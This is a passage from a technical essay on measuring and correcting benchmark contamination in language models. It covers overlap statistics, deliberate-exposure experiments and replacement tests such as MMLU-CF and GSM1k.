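For RACE, even these intervals are too narrow. The formula treats questions as independent, but one match in a passage flags all its questions, and a model that misreads the passage may get several wrong. The usual correction multiplies the width of the interval by √(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of questions per passage (about 3.5 for RACE) and ρ is the correlation between results on the same passage. The middle-school interval becomes −14.0 to −0.8 if ρ is 0.1, and widens to −15.2 to +0.4, which includes zero, if ρ is 0.3. Estimating ρ requires item-by-item results, which an auditor who runs the model can keep.

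On the high-school set, 45% of the items had a match. With ρ at 0.3, the top of the interval is 4.7 points, which would inflate the overall score by about 2 points. This is a useful upper limit on GPT-3's gain if the flagged and clean questions were otherwise alike.

### Flagged items may be easier or harder anyway

The exam questions that were copied onto the web probably differed from those that weren't, because web users don't choose questions at random. A question that appears on many revision sites may be a standard one on a topic that every textbook covers. Because that topic is common on the web, people may be more likely to copy the question, and a model may be more likely to answer it correctly.

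Comparing a model's scores on flagged and clean questions can mislead when easy questions are more likely to be online. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are hard, and a model that has memorized none of them correctly answers 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. If 60% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones are online, a check for online copies flags 45% of the benchmark. The model scores 80% on the flagged questions and 71% on the clean ones, a 9-point difference that contamination did not cause.

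The bias can also go in the opposite direction, as it may have in RACE's middle-school set. A long passage contains more 13-word runs than a short one, so it is more likely to match something on the web, and it may also be harder to read. Examiners may also adapt some passages from published articles and write simpler ones themselves, which would make the adapted passages match more often. Nobody has tested either explanation on RACE. Chance could also contribute, as could copies that give wrong answers.

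The effect of a match also depends on what the matching page contains. OpenAI found that every document matching DROP, a reading test based on Wikipedia, contained only the passage and none of the questions or answers. GPT-3 still scored 37.0 on DROP's flagged items and 29.5 on the clean ones. OpenAI attributed the gap to the clean items, about 7% of the test, being a slightly different mix of questions. OpenAI published no similar finding about the contents of RACE's matches, which could include whole exam pages with the answer key.

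The best check in that study compared GPT-3 with a model 25 times smaller, which has much less capacity to memorise. On PIQA, the test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 scored 89.9% on flagged items and 79.3% on clean ones, and the smaller model showed a similar decline on the clean items. OpenAI therefore suspected that the flagged questions were simply easier, but it could not prove this and marked its PIQA result with an asterisk.

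Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a question's difficulty is related to whether it is copied online. They separated MMLU questions found online with their answers from those found online without them. All 15 models they tested did worse on the questions without answers than on questions not found online, 14 of them by between 9 and 15 points. Seeing a question is unlikely to make a model that much worse at answering it. Li and colleagues suggest that these questions had no posted solutions because they were harder. If so, the questions with posted solutions may be easier than average, and part of any advantage models have on them may not come from memory.

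### Results for C-Eval, MMLU and the SAT

Li and colleagues put the most emphasis on their result for C-Eval, the Chinese exam benchmark. They scored five models separately on the clean questions and on those found online with an answer.

| Model | Clean | Question and answer online | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 67.2% | 81.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.2% | 62.9% | +6.7 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 55.1% | 58.9% | +3.8 |
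| Llama 2 7B | 31.4% | 33.6% | +2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.2% | 46.1% | −1.1 |

With 730 clean questions and 547 found with answers, the interval for Yi's difference is about 9 to 19 points. Only the differences for Yi and Qwen are clearly above zero. Yi's overall score was about 5.9 points higher than its score on the clean questions, so the 14 points are not the inflation of its score. Its accuracy was 80.0% on all flagged questions, which make up 46% of the set.

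The same table offers a partial control for difficulty. Li and colleagues treat Llama 2 and Mistral as English models and the other three as multilingual. If the copied questions were just easier, the English models should have scored higher on them too. Llama 2's score is too close to the guessing rate of 25% to show much, but Mistral's is not, and Mistral did slightly worse on the copied questions. Subtracting Mistral's difference from Yi's leaves 15.1 points, with an interval of roughly 8 to 22. This makes exposure a more likely explanation for Yi's difference but doesn't prove it, because a question on Chinese history or law may be easy only for a model trained on a lot of Chinese text.

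On MMLU, the same method found no consistent effect. The difference in scores between clean questions and those online with answers ranged from −2.1 to +2.8 points across 15 models, nine of which did better on the questions online with answers. Meta's search of its own training data found a larger difference on MMLU's humanities questions, where Llama 2 70B scored 9.8 points higher on contaminated questions than on clean ones.

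A more recent comparison by Balepur and colleagues averaged the accuracy of ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On MMLU, mean accuracy was 0.85 on flagged questions and 0.75 on the others. Because about 45% of questions were flagged, accuracy on the whole benchmark was about 4.5 points higher than on the unflagged questions alone. On mathematics questions from the SAT, the US college admission test, accuracy was lower on flagged questions (0.74) than on the others (0.79).

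Balepur and colleagues conclude that contaminated items tend to raise accuracy, which matches their averages over all 12 benchmarks (0.78 and 0.76). But accuracy was higher on the flagged items in only four of the 12. The differences in their table appear to be relative percentages, so the −11.20 for MMLU corresponds to about 10 percentage points.

MMLU's 10-point difference is also hard to interpret because the benchmark's 57 subjects vary widely in difficulty for the models. If questions from the easier subjects have more copies online, they make up a larger share of the flagged subset and raise its score even if contamination has no effect. An auditor can remove this effect by comparing flagged and clean questions within each subject and then averaging the differences, though questions within a subject can still differ in difficulty. Exam boards sometimes publish the share of students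 who answered each question correctly, and matching flagged and clean questions on that figure would help further.

### Choosing the threshold by its effect

Singh and colleagues use the score difference to choose the matching rule. They compared four rules for n-gram overlap on 13 benchmarks, using seven models with 1.4 to 65 billion parameters. They judged a rule better if the items it flagged were associated with a larger score gain. Measuring only the longest match in an item worked better overall than adding up all its matches, because the total can combine fragments from unrelated documents. Requiring matches longer than eight tokens missed exposed items, as did ignoring text that occurred only once in the training data. They conclude that many developers have underestimated the effect of contamination because their rules missed too many exposed items.

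That conclusion holds only if exposure caused the difference. A rule that happens to select easy questions would also produce a large gain, so the procedure would favor it. Trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the largest gain also inflates the estimate, unless the auditor allows for the number of attempts. Singh and colleagues describe their estimates as correlational.

Meta adopted this approach for its Llama 3 model family. Its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes picking, for each benchmark, the threshold with the largest significant gain across three model sizes. The estimated gains were high for PIQA and HellaSwag. For Natural Questions, a test of factual questions, Meta flagged 52% of the items and found virtually no effect. For MMLU-Pro, the check flagged so many items that too few clean ones remained for a good estimate.

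### Effects on rankings

Someone choosing between models may care less about how much contamination inflates scores than about whether it changes the ranking. Balepur and colleagues ranked their ten models on all 12 benchmarks together, then removed the flagged items and ranked the models again. The order did not change. GPT-5 stayed first, falling from 0.878 to 0.870, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed second, falling from 0.874 to 0.863. Removing the same number of items at random gave almost the same scores (0.871 for GPT-5), so little of the decline came from removing contaminated items in particular.

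Scores can be inflated even when the order of the models stays the same, because all the scores rise if every model has seen the same popular questions. The search also missed many copies, so some of the items treated as clean had been exposed. The order was also unlikely to change because the ranking pools 12 benchmarks, some with hardly any flagged items, and most of these models were several points apart.

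Contamination can more easily account for small gaps between models on a single test. The five base models that NVIDIA compared on RACE scored within 1.34 points of each other. Suppose two models could each answer 92% of the questions without help, and had seen 45% of the questions with their answers. If one recalled 30% of those answers and the other none, the first would score 1.1 points higher, which is most of the gap between the highest and lowest of NVIDIA's five scores.

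### Training models on test items deliberately

Researchers can isolate the effect of exposure by putting test items into the training data themselves. They choose the items at random, so the exposed ones are no easier on average than the rest, and they know how many times the model was trained on each one.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the case of school exams. The researchers trained models from scratch on web text mixed with questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and the easier part of ARC. They inserted questions at random points in training, either 4, 12, 32 or 144 times depending on the group, and held back 10,000 questions for comparison. They removed near-duplicate questions because these could have leaked answers to the held-back group. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per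 parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal.

| Parameters | Held back | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Four copies raised accuracy on the exposed questions by 5.9 points in the smallest model and 15.6 in the largest. The largest model got 47.9% of the held-back questions wrong, so its gain corresponds to recalling about 32% of the answers, or an m of about 0.32. For the smallest model, m is about 0.10. The earlier example's value of 0.3 is reasonable for a few exact copies in a model of this kind, but not for a modern model that has trained much longer.

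The effect of a single exposure is harder to measure. In preliminary runs, Bordt and colleagues often saw differences of one or two points, which were within their margin of error.

### Long answers take more copies to memorise

To answer a multiple-choice item, a model only has to rank one short option above three others, whereas to give a written solution it has to reproduce a long text without departing from it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested written solutions in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, using MATH, a set of competition problems with worked solutions. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems.

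With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as those with none. Accuracy jumped at around 100 copies, and in many set-ups it eventually came close to 100%. Bordt and colleagues' model of similar size (350 million parameters) gained 11 points on multiple-choice questions from four copies. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, but it suggests that multiple-choice exams are much easier to contaminate than exams with written answers.

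Schaeffer and colleagues also reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. On both versions, the contaminated models fell to the level of uncontaminated ones. Random sampling also reduced the gain. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, while at 1 it samples in proportion to the probabilities. Moving from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models, because one unlikely token can make the model depart from a memorised solution. The loss was greater for longer solutions, and this mechanism does not apply when the answer is a single letter.

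Exposure to a test set can change a model's probabilities well before it changes the model's score. Using a curve fitted to their results, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that one copy of the test set in the training data made the correct solutions more predictable for most models than unlimited clean training would have. Those models could not yet solve the problems. A positive result on a probability-based memorisation test therefore doesn't show that the score rose.

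### The question and answer have to be learned together

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, tested larger models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on translation, where the source sentence corresponds to the question and the human translation to the answer. They first removed the roughly 10% of test examples that were already in their training data. To compare different kinds of exposure, they then added the test examples to the training data 1, 10 or 100 times, as full pairs, as source sentences only or as translations only.

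Adding full pairs of source sentences and translations raised the score by up to 30 BLEU points for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 9 for the smaller one. BLEU measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, so these are not percentage points of accuracy. Kocyigit and colleagues also tested the models on the following year's examples, which they had not added, to check whether the models had become better translators in general. The gain on the added examples was up to 26 points larger than the gain on these. Adding only the source sentences or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects, which did not increase with more copies.

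This supports the usual view that input-only contamination does less harm, at least for models of this size. But exam papers that keep the answers on a separate page may still raise scores. When the source and the translation were in the training data as separate texts, the score rose more than with the translation alone, especially in the larger model. The rise was smaller than for full pairs, but a model can apparently connect some questions and answers that appear separately in its training data.

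Exposure had no measurable effect in languages that Kocyigit and colleagues had left out of the ordinary training data. After training on 100 copies of the Yoruba test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.3, compared with 1.4 before. A model seems to need some knowledge of a language before it can use leaked answers in that language. That may be another reason the English models gained so little from exposed C-Eval questions.

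### Models forget items as training continues

A copy of a test in the training data has its largest effect on the score shortly after the model has seen it. In one of Kocyigit and colleagues' runs, 100 copies of a German–English test raised the score by about 70 BLEU points at first, but the gain fell to about 40 points after another 100,000 training steps. Early exposure caused a large spike that faded, while late exposure caused a smaller one that faded less. Copies spread evenly through training had the largest effect at the end of training.

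Bordt and colleagues found that further training can completely erase the advantage a model gains from seeing test questions. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on questions repeated up to 144 times, then continued training it on new text. After about five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of further training, the model did no better on the questions it had seen than on those held back. Some of the advantage remained when the later training repeated the same 100 million tokens.

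They also tested OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Inserting four copies of each of four benchmarks partway through its training raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. On the easier part of ARC, the score no longer differed significantly from the original.

Modern developers train far beyond the Chinchilla ratio. OLMo-7B was trained on 17.5 times as many tokens as the ratio gives for its size, and Llama 3 70B on more than ten times as many. Each test question is therefore a tiny part of the data, and a great deal of new text follows it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a few copies of a question probably make no difference in many such training runs. They tested this directly only on models of up to 7 billion parameters. For Llama 3 405B, they relied on a calculation of how much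 each stage of training contributes to the final weights, which suggests that the model has forgotten roughly the first tenth of its data.

Popular exam questions are not the kind of contamination that models forget most easily. They are copied across many sites and crawls, so copies are likely to appear throughout training, and both teams found that contamination spread out in this way persisted longest. A developer may also add exam-style data near the end of pretraining or during fine-tuning, which leaves little further training for the model to forget it. However, the experiments used exact copies in the format of the test, and real web pages vary more.

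### LeakScale: answers a model cannot work out

Even with random assignment, a correct answer to an exposed exam question may come from recall or ability. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) removes ability from the test by using 2,048 small programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task has a code name and four possible values, and a private list determines which value is correct. Nothing in the task reveals the correct value, so a model that has not seen the list can only guess.

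Singh split the tasks of each type in half and fine-tuned two adapters for each combination of model and task type, eight in all. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to an otherwise unchanged model. Singh trained one adapter of each pair on the answers to one half of the tasks and the second on the answers to the other half, with each answer in two formats and each format repeated 32 times. Each task therefore served as its own control, because only one of the two adapters had been trained on its answer.

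| Model | Tasks | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 2.8 to 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 5.7 to 8.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 9.9 to 11.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 3.0 to 5.6 |

The unexposed scores are at the guessing rate, which confirms that the answers cannot be worked out from the tasks. The exposed models recalled between 4% and 14% of the answers, according to the formula. That is surprisingly little for 64 exposures, but the settings may explain it. Singh chose a different adapter scale for each combination of model and task type. The scales ranged from 0.28 to 0.44, which appears to mean that the adapters ran at less than half strength. The sampling temperature was 1.8 for Gemma on SQL and 0.7 for the other three combinations.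 The gains therefore show that exposure raised the scores, but their size and the differences between the models are weak evidence about ordinary contamination. Singh also states that the experiment measures deliberate fine-tuning, not natural exposure on the web, and that the intervals do not cover variation between training runs.

The gains persisted after rewording. They were 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks and 2.8 to 5.6 points when the names of database columns or data fields changed. In the MATH experiment, rewording eliminated the gain. The results may differ because every version of a LeakScale task kept the same code name, which a model could use to recall the answer however the rest of the task was worded. A proper name or an unusual set of figures in an exam question might work the same way, so a model may still recall a memorised answer if a paraphrase keeps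 "Rowland Hill".

### Choosing an estimate

The formula is best for setting limits on a published score. A model that scores 93% on RACE, near the top of NVIDIA's comparison, would have scored 91.9% without exposure if it had seen 45% of the items with their answers and recalled 30% of those. If it had recalled all the items it saw, that figure would be 87.3%. The limit depends heavily on c, which nobody outside the developer knows for such a model. With 90% of the items exposed and perfect recall, a score of 93% would be compatible with an accuracy of 30% without exposure.

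An auditor needs a model's item-by-item results to find out whether it gained on a given benchmark. The auditor can then compare the model's actual errors on flagged and clean items, matching questions by subject and using uncertainty intervals that allow for shared passages. The comparison should include a second model that is unlikely to have memorised the items, such as one whose training data predates the copies. If both models do equally well on the flagged items, those items are probably easier, but if only the suspect model does better, exposure is the more likely reason. The method fails when nearly every item has a match, as happened with MMLU-Pro.

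Experiments that deliberately expose a model to benchmark questions give the best causal evidence, and developers can use them to decide how much cleaning of the training data is worthwhile. They suggest that a few copies seen early in a long training run have little effect, while repeated copies with answers, or copies added late, have a much larger effect. The gain ranged from nothing to more than 50 points depending on the number of copies, the size of the model and the training that followed, so the results cannot be used to correct another model's score.

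To choose between models, the auditor can rank them again on the clean items and check whether the order holds. Even if it does, a lead of one or two points on an old exam benchmark is too small to rely on, because the models may have memorized different amounts of the contaminated items that the search missed.

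## Replacing compromised questions and comparing the scores

Testers can drop, rewrite or replace benchmark questions they no longer trust, but each remedy can also change how hard the test is. A model may therefore score lower on the repaired test because its memorised answers no longer help, or because the questions are harder or faulty.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Effect on difficulty |
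|---|---|---|---|
| Drop flagged items | Copies the search found | Copies the search missed | Harder, if easy questions spread more |
| Reorder options and reword | Memorised letters, some memorised wording | Recall from names, figures and content | Small, unless the options change |
| Write a parallel form | Memory of the old items | Practice with the question type | Unknown until someone tests it |
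| Use an exam sat after training ended | Copies of that paper | Older questions that examiners adapted | Varies from year to year |
| Keep the new items private | Copies of a released file | Leaks through test runs | None |

Dropping flagged items takes the least work. In a reading test, it makes sense to drop the whole passage, because questions on the same passage tend to leak together. The rest of the test still contains whatever the search missed, and the BenchMarker tool missed 44% of the exposed items in its validation sample. Dropping items can also lower a score that was never inflated. In the earlier example, where easy questions were more likely to be online, the score of a model that had memorised nothing would fall from 75% to 71%.

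### How much reordering and rewording remove

Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) measured this in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, using models whose score inflation was known. They fine-tuned two small models on half the questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder revision of MMLU. They also trained clean versions on the other half for comparison, so that both versions had equal exposure to the format. All scores below are for the first half, the leaked questions.

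| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| Exposed model, original questions | 60.6% | 69.4% |
| Exposed model, reworded | 58.1% | 64.3% |
| Exposed model, options reordered | 53.1% | 55.1% |
| Exposed model, both changes | 51.8% | 53.3% |

Rewording removed only 15% to 21% of the inflation. Reordering removed 44% to 58%, and the two together removed 51% to 65%. On questions the exposed models had not seen, both changes together lowered scores by less than two points, so they hardly made the test harder.

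Reordering the options probably worked well because the models had learned the letter of the correct option. A model that had learned the option's text from a homework page could still find it in a new position. The accuracy figures also make the method look better than it is. After reordering, Llama's probabilities on individual questions were slightly further from the clean model's than before, so the two models were often right on different questions.

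### MMLU-CF

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-CF*, combined several remedies in a replacement for MMLU. The team, from Microsoft Research, extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions with answers from public websites and cleaned them down to about 1.66 million. GPT-4o rated their difficulty from 0 to 9, and the team sampled 50,000, centred on level 6. Three language models then checked the sample for quality and safety. The team kept 20,000 questions and applied three rules:

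1. GPT-4o rewords the question.
2. The options change order, except for a final "all of the above" or "none of the above".
3. In half the questions, "None of the other choices" replaces one option, which may be the correct one.

Zhao and colleagues published 10,000 of these questions for validation and kept the other 10,000 private as the test. All 50 models in their comparison scored lower on the private test than on MMLU.

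| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF | Change in points | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 92.3% | 80.3% | −12.0 | 1 → 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% | 76.3% | −14.5 | 2 → 2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 73.4% | −14.6 | 4 → 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.3% | 68.8% | −17.5 | 7 → 11 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.3% | 63.7% | −18.6 | 13 → 20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.2% | 63.9% | −11.3 | 25 → 19 |

(The published table gives DeepSeek-R1's change as −13.5, which does not match its two scores.)

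Zhao and colleagues see the drops and the new ranking as signs of contamination in MMLU. The ranking is weak evidence because the MMLU scores come from different set-ups. For example, Llama 3.1 70B was allowed written reasoning, and several Qwen2.5 scores are for a corrected version of MMLU.

Most of the drop could have other causes. GPT-4o scored 79.8% on the MMLU-CF questions before any rewriting, so 8.2 of the 14.6 points it lost come from the choice of questions. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose harder questions, whereas nearly a third of MMLU is below difficulty level 4. Rewording and reordering lowered the score by another 1.9 points, and the third rule, which they acknowledge makes questions harder, lowered it by 4.5.

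They also applied the rules to MMLU, which allows a fairer comparison. If models had memorised MMLU more than the new questions, the first two rules should lower their scores more on MMLU than on the new questions.

| Points lost to rewording and reordering | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On MMLU | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| On MMLU-CF questions | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Extra loss on MMLU | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

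The March 2026 audit lacked this comparison. The extra loss is consistent with contamination, but it is small. It probably understates the inflation, because the new questions were also on public websites and these two rules leave part of any inflation in place. Even so, it gives no reason to attribute the whole 14.6 points to contamination.

### Faulty replacements

A faulty question can lower a model's score whether or not the model has memorised any questions. One sample from MMLU-CF's public half asks what a diode can do and gives "Demodulator" as the answer, although "Rectifier", a diode's most familiar use, is also an option. Another asks for the advantages of electron beam welding and marks a single advantage as correct, although "All of these" is also an option. When the MMLU-CF team reviewed 200 questions by hand, those questions' accuracy rose from 86% to 99.5%, but this does not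 correct errors in the other 19,800.

The third rule would cause particular problems in a reading test. Many RACE questions ask for the best title for a passage, and that title is correct only because it is better than the other three. If "None of the other choices" replaces it, the next-best title may be a defensible answer.

MMLU-Pro has a similar problem. Its makers used language models to write extra distractors, raising the number of options from four to ten. Balepur and colleagues compared it with MMLU:

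| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Found online | 45% | 24% |
| Distractors judged implausible | 7% | 17% |
| Distractors judged correct | 10% | 22% |
| Mean accuracy of ten models | 79% | 63% |

In one question, the keyed answer is that an element's atomic number changes by "zero", and a distractor reads "does not change". A model that knows the answer has to guess which of the two the answer key marks as correct. If an extra 12% of questions have a second correct answer, and models split evenly between the two, that alone lowers scores by about 6 points.

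More options also make guessing less successful. A model that knows 72% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 79% with four options and 74.8% with ten. Faulty distractors and guessing could therefore account for about 10 of the 16 points. This estimate is rough, since language models judged the distractors and MMLU-Pro has harder questions by design.

Asking a language model to repair the questions does not reliably help. Balepur and colleagues gave three models questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, along with a list of each question's writing errors. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the models introduced a new error in 56% to 68% of them.

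### GSM1k, a parallel form written by people

A parallel form is a new set of items that measures the same ability at the same difficulty. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues modelled on the school mathematics set GSM8K (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Writers saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number, without help from a language model. A second person then solved each new problem, and 1,419 of the 2,108 drafts passed because the two answers matched. A general audit reduced these to 1,375, and the team kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

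They then tested the match in three ways:

- People tried to pick the one new problem out of a set of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing gives 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

The last two checks are weaker than they look. With 14 people, the difference of 0.29 problems has a margin of error of roughly 0.8. The two old models are so poor at arithmetic that even a real difference in difficulty would barely change their scores.

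Models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, according to the current version of the GSM1k paper. Some sources, such as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), give 13% instead. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems, so even the affected models had not just memorised answers.

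Zhang and colleagues doubt that leaked questions explain the whole gap. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K text tended to have larger drops in score, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models, whose public training data contained a few GSM8K problems, assigned the text high probability but showed almost no drop. Another model had one of the largest drops although it did not assign the text an especially high probability. A developer can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on it, by collecting similar practice problems or keeping whichever version of the model scores best.

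These results cover models available up to July 2024. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025. If they did, developers can crawl it as easily as GSM8K, so testing a newer model requires a new version of the test.

### Separating difficulty from inflation

Suppose a suspect model's training data covers years when the old exam was online, while an older reference model's data ends before the exam appeared. Both models take the old exam and a new one, each with 1,000 questions. If the older model can answer a fair share of the questions, the change in its score can show how much of the suspect model's drop comes from difficulty.

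| | Old form | New form | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 88% | 78% | −10 |
| Reference model | 70% | 64% | −6 |

The reference model has memorised neither form, so its 6-point drop estimates the change in difficulty. Subtracting those 6 points from the suspect model's 10-point drop leaves 4 points of apparent inflation.

Simple subtraction assumes that harder questions cost both models the same number of points, which is doubtful when one is much closer to 100%. Log-odds handle this better:

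L(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The reference model's log-odds fall from 0.85 on the old form to 0.58 on the new one, a change of 0.27. The suspect model's log-odds on the new form are 1.27. Adding 0.27 gives 1.54, or 82.3%, which is the score to expect on the old form without memorisation. The inflation is therefore 5.7 points rather than 4.

Neither estimate is precise. If the four scores are treated as independent, the 4-point figure has a 95% margin of error of about 5.3 points. With 5,000 questions per form, the margin would be about 2.3 points. A second reference model would help show whether the first was unusually weak on the new form.

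### Equating and secure item banks

Organisations that run human exams face the same problem every time they issue a new paper. They use equating, a set of methods for putting scores from different forms on one scale. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI testing should adopt methods of this kind. Much of their proposal rests on item response theory, which gives the probability that a test-taker answers item i correctly:

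P = c + (1 − c) × σ(α(θ − β))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, β the item's difficulty, α how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers, and c the chance of a correct guess. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The log-odds calculation above is the special case with no guessing and the same α for every item.

A tester can link two forms of a test by putting some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both. The anchors have to be uncontaminated. If models have memorised them, the models look more able than they are, the new questions look harder than they are, and equating inflates scores on the new form too.

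Exam organisations also keep unused questions in secure banks, limit how often each one appears and retire those that have leaked. Adaptive testing makes a bank last longer by choosing questions to suit each test-taker. A common rule picks the question with the largest value of α² × P × (1 − P), where P is the test-taker's chance of answering correctly and α measures how well the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. If α is 1, the value is 0.25 for a question a model has an even chance of getting right, and under 0.05 for one it would get right 95% of the time. Zhuang and colleagues cite work in which 50 well-chosen questions gave almost the same ranking of models as nearly 1,000. At 50 questions per test, a bank of 10,000 could test 200 models without repeating a question. In practice the rule keeps choosing the same informative questions, so limits on how often each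 one appears are still needed.

The comparison with human exams has limits. A student may remember a few questions, but a company that runs a model through its own service can log every one. The tester also needs answers from many models to estimate a question's difficulty, β, and each trial exposes the questions. If some of those models have already seen a question, it will look easier than it is. Zhuang and colleagues suggest looking for models that answer hard questions correctly but miss easy ones, though they accept that researchers have not yet established how far these methods apply to AI as well as people.

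### New exams and new passages

A national exam such as the gaokao has a new paper every year, with a known date. The tester needs a paper that students sat after the training cut-off of every model being compared. A model's release date is not a safe substitute for that cut-off, because later training stages may use newer text.

A new exam paper can contain old questions, because examiners reuse familiar problems with different numbers. Before counting a question as new, the tester should search web pages dated before the exam for the question and close variants of it.

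Such variants can be common in training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are differently worded items that could help a model learn to solve a test problem. They found at least one for 75.9% of the problems in a test set from the programming competition site CodeForces, and easier problems were more likely to have one. The count does not show whether the duplicates or the competition problems came first, so some duplicates may derive from those problems.

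Zhao and colleagues note that LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new competition problems, revealed drops in the scores of some models, including DeepSeek's. Zhuang and colleagues cite a similar finding that models do better on benchmarks that predate their training data than on newer ones. Both comparisons need a correction for difficulty, since newer questions may simply be harder.

For reading tests, the passage has to be new as well. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) made an early attempt to automate this in *LatestEval*. They collected research papers, BBC news articles and software manuals from one week in July 2023. With help from GPT-4, a program found statements such as definitions or reasons, wrote a question about each and replaced the original sentence with a placeholder. The model being tested had to infer the missing statement from the rest of the passage. The method produced 6,899 questions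 from 1,500 passages.

The passages were about as hard for models to predict as new Wikipedia articles, or harder, so there was no sign of memorisation. The team left out Llama 2 because its training data might have included text from the same month. New material can therefore be assumed to be unseen only for a short time.

The questions had more faults than a good exam would. Of the 783 that people checked, 36 had an answer that was not faithful to the passage, 46 could not be answered after the deletion, and 17 still had the answer in the text. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes guessed the right answer even to unanswerable questions, presumably from general knowledge.

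### Keeping the new questions private

A private set protects questions only until someone tests a model on them. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to commercial services, so they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that private tests make it harder for outsiders to check results and can put open-source developers at a disadvantage.

Comparing scores on MMLU-CF's public and private halves can also reveal leaks. Before publication, most models' scores on the two halves differed by no more than half a point. If developers later train on the public half, their models should score higher on it than on the private half. With 10,000 questions in each half, a model that scores about 70% can show a gap of up to 1.3 points by chance. By the inflation formula, recalling the answers to about 4% of the public questions would produce a gap that large.

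### Familiarity that survives new questions

The leak detector assumes that training on the public half improves scores only on that half. Spiesberger and colleagues show that this can be wrong. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, and tested it on both halves.

| Training material | Half used in training | Other half | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
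| None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| Similar text, not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% |

Exact copies raised the score by more than 20 points, but the two halves differed by only 0.6 points, so a tester who compared them would have found nothing wrong. The model did not improve on the control, a different set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call exposure to semantic duplicates "soft contamination". They use "shallow generalisation" for gains that extend to new questions in the same benchmark but not to related tests.

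The researchers repeated the experiment with four duplicates of each item among 10,000 training examples, an amount based on their search of Olmo 3's data. After ten passes, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse. The usual filters offer little protection, since none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates the researchers had found.

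The pattern did not hold on logic-grid puzzles, where semantic duplicates barely helped. On a programming benchmark, they also raised the score on the control test from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests that the model learned a broader skill. The MuSR control is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it. The training examples also included worked reasoning by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so some of the gain may come from learning a good method.

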